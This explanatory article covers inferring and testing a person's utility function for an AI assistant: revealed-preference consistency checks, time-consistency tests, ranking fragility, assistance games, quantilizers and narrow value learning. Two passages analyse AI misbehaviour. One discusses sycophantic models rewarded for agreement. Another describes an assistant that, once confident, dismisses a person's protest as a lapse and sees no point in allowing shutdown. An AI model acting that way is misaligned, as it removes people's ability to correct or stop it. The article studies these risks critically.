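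*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026) calls the general problem "alignment myopia", meaning a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. The paper reviews possible conflicts between these in how people think, get along with others, manage their emotions and see themselves. One study it cites followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year. They became more productive at first, but their expertise gradually declined.

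The review bases its argument on other people's studies, and it doesn't attribute every harm it lists to training methods. It also includes cases in which immediate and later benefits go together. For example, someone who practises a difficult conversation with an AI can be more confident when they have it with a person.

*Position* (2026) also argues that judgements from a single session reward agreement and reassurance even when these lead to worse outcomes later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting people's judgements as the consequences unfold rather than immediately.

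The three companies have described different measures:

- OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and that it would be willing to block a release because of a model's behaviour even if users seemed to like the model. It had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, without explaining how it would measure this.
- At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They measured how close people felt to it, how much they told it and whether they regretted doing so, as well as their willingness to ask it for personal advice. They also tested whether people would accept impossible suggestions from an AI. Several of the changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the chatbot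 had personal information about the user.
- At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues measured the risks in real conversations and called for preference models that explicitly reward answers which leave people in charge of their own beliefs and decisions.

These accounts describe tests, research and plans, but none describes a company training a chatbot on what its users thought months later. Denton and colleagues write that evidence about long-term effects generally arrives after a model has been developed and rarely influences how developers train it. Following people for months is expensive, and it's hard to separate a chatbot's effects from those of everything else in their lives. The models also change quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of launching it, so a user who reported regrets after a year would have been describing several versions.

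Companies that recommend videos and posts have tried to look further ahead, mostly by measuring whether people keep coming back. Denton and colleagues point out that this can reward addiction. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the person with the gaming clips keeps coming back as long as the visits are worth anything to them, even if they don't want most of the clips.

Even with better measures, developers would still have to choose what to do with the results. Denton and colleagues don't want them to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for people, partly because cultures differ about what a good life is. If an assistant writes a student's program for them, the student saves an evening and misses some practice. A company could measure both effects a year later, but a student who wants to become a programmer would have good reason to weigh them differently from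 one who only needs to pass the course.

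## Testing an inferred utility function before an AI acts on it

OpenAI recognised what was wrong with its GPT-4o update only after releasing it. The designers of an assistant for the person with the games could run five tests on the inferred utility function to find many faults before the AI acts on it. The first three tests mostly need a computer and data the designers already have, while the other two take some of the person's time.

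### 1. Look for contradictions among the choices

Economists can check whether any utility function would explain a set of purchases. Someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another presumably likes the first at least as much. These comparisons form chains, so someone who chose A over B and B over C seems to like A at least as much as C. Purchases satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, if whenever a chain puts A at or above C, the person never bought C when A would have cost less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with the amount of each good explains them all.

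*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example with two budgets. We can adapt it by giving the person with the games 100 dollars a month to spend on hours at a gaming café and hours with a tutor.

| | Price of an hour of games | Price of an hour of tutoring | What the person buys for 100 dollars | What the other month's purchase would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
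| March | 5 | 10 | 4 hours of games, 8 of tutoring | 50 |
| April | 10 | 5 | 10 hours of games | 80 |

In March the person could have bought ten hours of games for 50 dollars but chose the mixture. In April they could have bought the mixture for 80 dollars but spent 100 dollars on games. If the person always prefers more of either good, no utility function explains both purchases.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. Designers multiply every budget by the same number e, between 0 and 1, work out what else the person could have afforded with the reduced budgets, and find the largest e that leaves no contradiction. When e is below 0.8, April's budget no longer covers the mixture, so the index here is 0.8. Polisson and Quah (2024) explain in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat’s Efficiency Index* that an index of 0.95 means, roughly, that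 some utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as anything more than 5% cheaper. Echenique points out that buying each bundle in the other month would have saved 35%, so an index of 0.8 doesn't mean that 20% of the money was wasted.

The index means little without a comparison with random choice. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,055 supermarket customers who also took part in an experiment on risk. The index averaged 0.946 for their purchases of meat and vegetables over two years and 0.941 in the experiment, and random choices from the same budgets rarely scored above 0.9. But a customer's score in one setting didn't predict their score in the other. In a stricter comparison with random behaviour, 77% of the customers passed as approximate utility maximisers in the experiment and only 23% in the supermarket. Designers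 should therefore test each area of a person's life separately.

They should also keep the number of goods small. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) prove that if the number of purchases stays fixed and prices vary enough, the share of all possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In their illustration with two budgets, the share is about 82% for two goods and 95% for three. A shopping log with hundreds of products could pass a GARP test regardless of what the person wanted.

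The person's choices fail the test if their index is no better than random choices would produce. A middling index needs a closer look because it doesn't measure how often the person departs from their usual preferences. Echenique describes one shopper who follows the same preferences in nine periods out of ten and another who switches between two sets of preferences every period, and both score 0.8. The designers then compute the index separately for advance choices and on-the-spot choices, and again for both together. If it is high for each and low for the combination, the person probably has two fairly orderly sets of preferences, and the designers shouldn't fit one function to the pooled data. If the evening choices contradict each other, the designers need more of them before they infer much.

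Passing the check shows that some utility function fits the choices, but not which one. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes running the same check on an AI's own choices, which needs no human ratings. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in an earlier study, better than people in comparable experiments. He stresses that an AI can pass every such check and still have a terrible objective.

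### 2. Plan again from a later date

A tester can have the AI plan the person's next month, then move its clock forward ten days, assume everything went as expected, and have it plan again. If the two plans differ for the remaining days, the objective is time-inconsistent.

When the AI discounts rewards, a quicker check is to compare the weights it gives to the same future days at two different times. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if its later weights are its original weights multiplied by a single number. Suppose the AI uses the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + d) for a reward d days away. At the start, days 10 and 11 have weights of 1/11 and 1/12. On day 10, their weights are 1 and 1/2, so the first has grown elevenfold and the second only sixfold, and the objective fails the check. With a constant discount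 factor, both weights would grow by the same factor.

Lattimore and Hutter show how bad a failure can be with an agent that can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. The agent counts only rewards from the current step and the next, so it always prefers to wait once more and never collects anything. An agent that counted all rewards up to a fixed date, such as an exam, would keep to its plan. They also prove that nearly consistent weights on rewards over time cause only small losses, so designers needn't worry about rounding errors.

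The fix depends on the cause. If the designers used hyperbolic discounting to model the person's lapses and it ended up in the AI's own objective, they should remove it from the objective but keep it in the model of the person. If the change of plan comes from adding desires with different discount factors, they can let the weights on those desires change over time, as Pitis does.

Running this test on the person means asking them to choose on two real dates, and a change of mind doesn't prove that temptation caused it. In the experiments reported in *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015), at least half the participants were time-consistent. About half of the others had stationary preferences, meaning that on any given day, delaying both payments equally didn't change which one they preferred. A pull towards the present can't explain why these people changed their choices. Their preferences or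 circumstances must have changed between the dates, so designers who corrected for temptation would be correcting for the wrong cause.

### 3. Change the mixture of evidence

The designers can refit the function with on-the-spot choices making up 0% of the data, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and record which pairs of options switch order. Fruit and chocolate switched at an even mixture in the earlier example. If a pair stays in the same order throughout, the designers don't need to decide how to weigh the sources for that pair. If it switches near the mixture they happened to collect, its order reflects their sampling more than the person's preferences.

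A few individual choices can matter as much as a whole source. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, developed a program to find them. It estimates how much each comparison contributes to the gap between two options, removes the most influential comparisons and refits the ranking to see whether it changes. They tried it on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which chatbot came first. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert raters and carefully written questions, were harder to overturn.

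The program checks about 50,000 comparisons in under three minutes on an ordinary computer. It can miss fragile rankings, but any reversal it reports is real, because it has dropped the relevant votes and refitted the ranking.

For the person with the games, the influential evenings might be three spent ill with flu. The designers could then exclude those evenings or collect more data. If the ranking instead depends on the share of data from each source, more data won't help, because the sources really do disagree. The designers must then choose which desires count or leave the pair unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel would.

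### 4. Predict what the person will say months later

Testers should leave some evenings out of the data used to fit the function. They should ask the person about those evenings after a week, three months and a year, and compare the answers with the function's predictions. Several dates are better than one because people's regrets about work and play can change with time. The AI shouldn't advise the person during the test, because its advice may bring about the answers it predicted.

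No function will predict all of a person's answers, because people sometimes answer the same question differently. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports an experiment in which 404 people answered 60 questions in each of three to five sessions, choosing which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. A function that wrongly predicts 10% of someone's later judgements may therefore be about as good as possible, so designers should repeat some questions to find out how many errors to expect.

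Errors beyond that level are a failure, and their pattern suggests what to do. In the kidney experiment, models fitted to each person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For the least stable group, three of the four models tested over time also became less accurate as participants answered more questions. Growing errors suggest the person is changing and the designers will need to keep refitting the model. If the person with the games keeps saying that a free evening was worth more than predicted, the inferred balance between play and work is probably wrong.

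In later sessions of the kidney experiment, some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. The designers should therefore ask for reasons as well as choices. The experiment lasted at most two weeks, so it can't show how large the errors would become over months.

### 5. Ask about the options that divide the fits

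Developers can fit several utility functions that explain the data equally well, score a long list of options with each, and sort the options by how much the scores differ. They can then ask the person about the options with the largest differences.

The simulated career from earlier illustrates this. Five possible functions split the weight on achievement between the feeling of achievement and real achievement, with the feeling getting 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. All five score work at 3 and play at 2, but they score the simulated career anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5. If the person says they would rather work than spend the evening in the simulation, the function that ranks the simulation above work is wrong. If they would also rather play than spend the evening in the simulation, only the function that gives the feeling no weight fits their answers.

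Fitted utility functions can differ even if designers don't deliberately vary anything. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained ten reward models on the same data and found that they disagreed about the same answers, partly because the data were limited and partly because training involves chance. But such fits may share a mistake. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies training with several AI judges, cautions that combining judges does not remove the biases they share. Ten functions fitted to the evening log without a model of temptation would all rank play first, so the test would reveal no disagreement to ask about. Designers should therefore also vary the assumptions, such as whether lapses are mistakes and whether the person wants work for its own sake.

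The list should also include options that only a capable AI could arrange, because the person's history doesn't cover them. If the person can't answer, or answers differently in the morning and the evening, asking more questions may not help.

### Acting only where the functions agree

If several functions pass the tests, the designers could keep them all and have the AI act only when the functions agree. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that an AI making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a single complete ranking of outcomes. He starts from proofs in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different people in them. The proofs show that several principles most people find compelling together rank outcomes in a circle, so any complete ranking must violate at least one of the principles.

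Eckersley suggests two alternatives. The first is a partial ranking, which can leave two outcomes unranked. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an AI has to be unsure about at least two of the three comparisons to break the circle. If it is unsure only about C and A, it can still infer from the other two that A beats C.

The second is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one comparison in the circle, so the comparisons' chances of being violated add up to at least 1. In a circle of three, at least one comparison therefore has at least a one-third chance of being violated. The AI could then take the option most likely to be best if it leads the next by some margin, and otherwise ask for help.

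Eckersley conjectures that powerful AI with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower people, since it wouldn't be sure it knew best. He offers no proof, and an AI could be unsure how much a person values play relative to work even though gaining more control would score well under every utility function it considers.

A set of functions needn't be large. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fitted sets of reward models to the way people's votes split between two answers. Two to four models often matched the split noticeably better than the best possible single model, which could only reflect the majority's preference. A person's morning and evening preferences could be treated as two voters.

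The main drawback of waiting for the functions to agree is that the AI will often do nothing. If ten functions each ranked a pair of options correctly 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all ten would be right only 35% of the time. Inaction can also favour one function over another. If the morning function ranks locking the console above leaving it unlocked and the evening function ranks them the other way round, an AI that waits for agreement leaves the console unlocked, which is the outcome the evening function ranks higher. The AI could still act where the functions agree, for example by ordering a decent dinner.

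Ignoring disputed cases can also mean missing a danger. *Judging the Judges* notes that a filter that drops answers when the judges disagree may drop the cases in which one judge has correctly spotted a danger. If only one utility function predicts disaster, that should be a reason to investigate.

### Staying unsure and asking

In an assistance game, the AI and the person share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. The AI learns about it from what the person does and says, which gives it a reason to ask before acting. Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance that locking the console would be worth 4 points to the person and a 40% chance that it would be worth −5. Locking it without asking is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. If the annoyance of being asked takes away half a point and the person answers correctly, asking first is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.9.

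Critics object that this reason to ask disappears as the AI learns. Once it is 98% sure that the lock would help, locking without asking is worth 3.82 and asking is worth 3.42. With these numbers, it stops asking when it is more than 90% sure. If the person then protests, the AI can treat the protest as the lapse it expected. For the same reason, it may see no point in letting them switch it off.

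This can cause harm because an AI with a poor model of temptation can be just as sure when it is wrong as when it is right. Designers could require it to ask however sure it is. It would then ask because of a separate rule rather than because it was uncertain, and the person would have to put up with the questions.

Eckersley adds that learning from people doesn't remove conflicts among their principles, so an AI that ends up with one complete ranking must still violate some of those principles. Asking the person works best when they have an answer the AI doesn't know, and less well when they would give a different answer tomorrow.

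### Optimising less

Quantilizers, which pick at random among the better ordinary options, also limit the harm from errors that nobody has found. If the AI picks from the top tenth of the person's usual evenings, no kind of evening can become more than ten times as common as before. A disastrous kind of evening that used to happen once in a thousand could then happen at most once in a hundred, or once in ten if the AI picks from the top hundredth.

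This method makes the AI less useful, because it can't arrange an evening better than any the person already has. The risk also adds up over time, since one disaster in a hundred evenings means three or four a year. The method also relies on the person's ordinary evenings being reasonably safe. It guards against strange options with inflated scores, but not against a function that puts ordinary evenings in the wrong order. For example, if the function wrongly ranks play above work, the top tenth will be evenings of play.

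### Settling for narrower goals

The designers could also have the AI learn only the person's current subgoals instead of an idealised utility function. In his Arbital essay, Christiano gives three reasons to think this could achieve more than it seems to.

Some subgoals are both clear and powerful. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources and understand what they want. An AI could pursue these with all its ingenuity and let people decide later what the resources are for. It could also keep asking questions as circumstances change, so it wouldn't have to guess about situations far from anything it had seen.

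His second reason is that an AI could help people deliberate without knowing what they will conclude. Someone who makes a mistake in an argument has failed at what they were trying to do at that moment, so the AI can correct it without knowing their deepest values. His third reason is that people with capable assistants may be able to make and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, in which case help with short-term goals would be enough.

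Christiano has doubts about plans much better than people's own. He also concedes that the AI would need a reliable concept of "meaningful control", and that the link between narrow value learning and controlling very capable AI isn't well understood.

Pitis's procrastinator poses a problem for the third reason, because helping them with their goal every evening leads to the outcome they like least. They could instead give the assistant a narrow goal in the morning, such as keeping the console off until nine. That instruction is clear and requires no theory of what they ultimately want, but at eight they may give an equally clear instruction to turn the console on.
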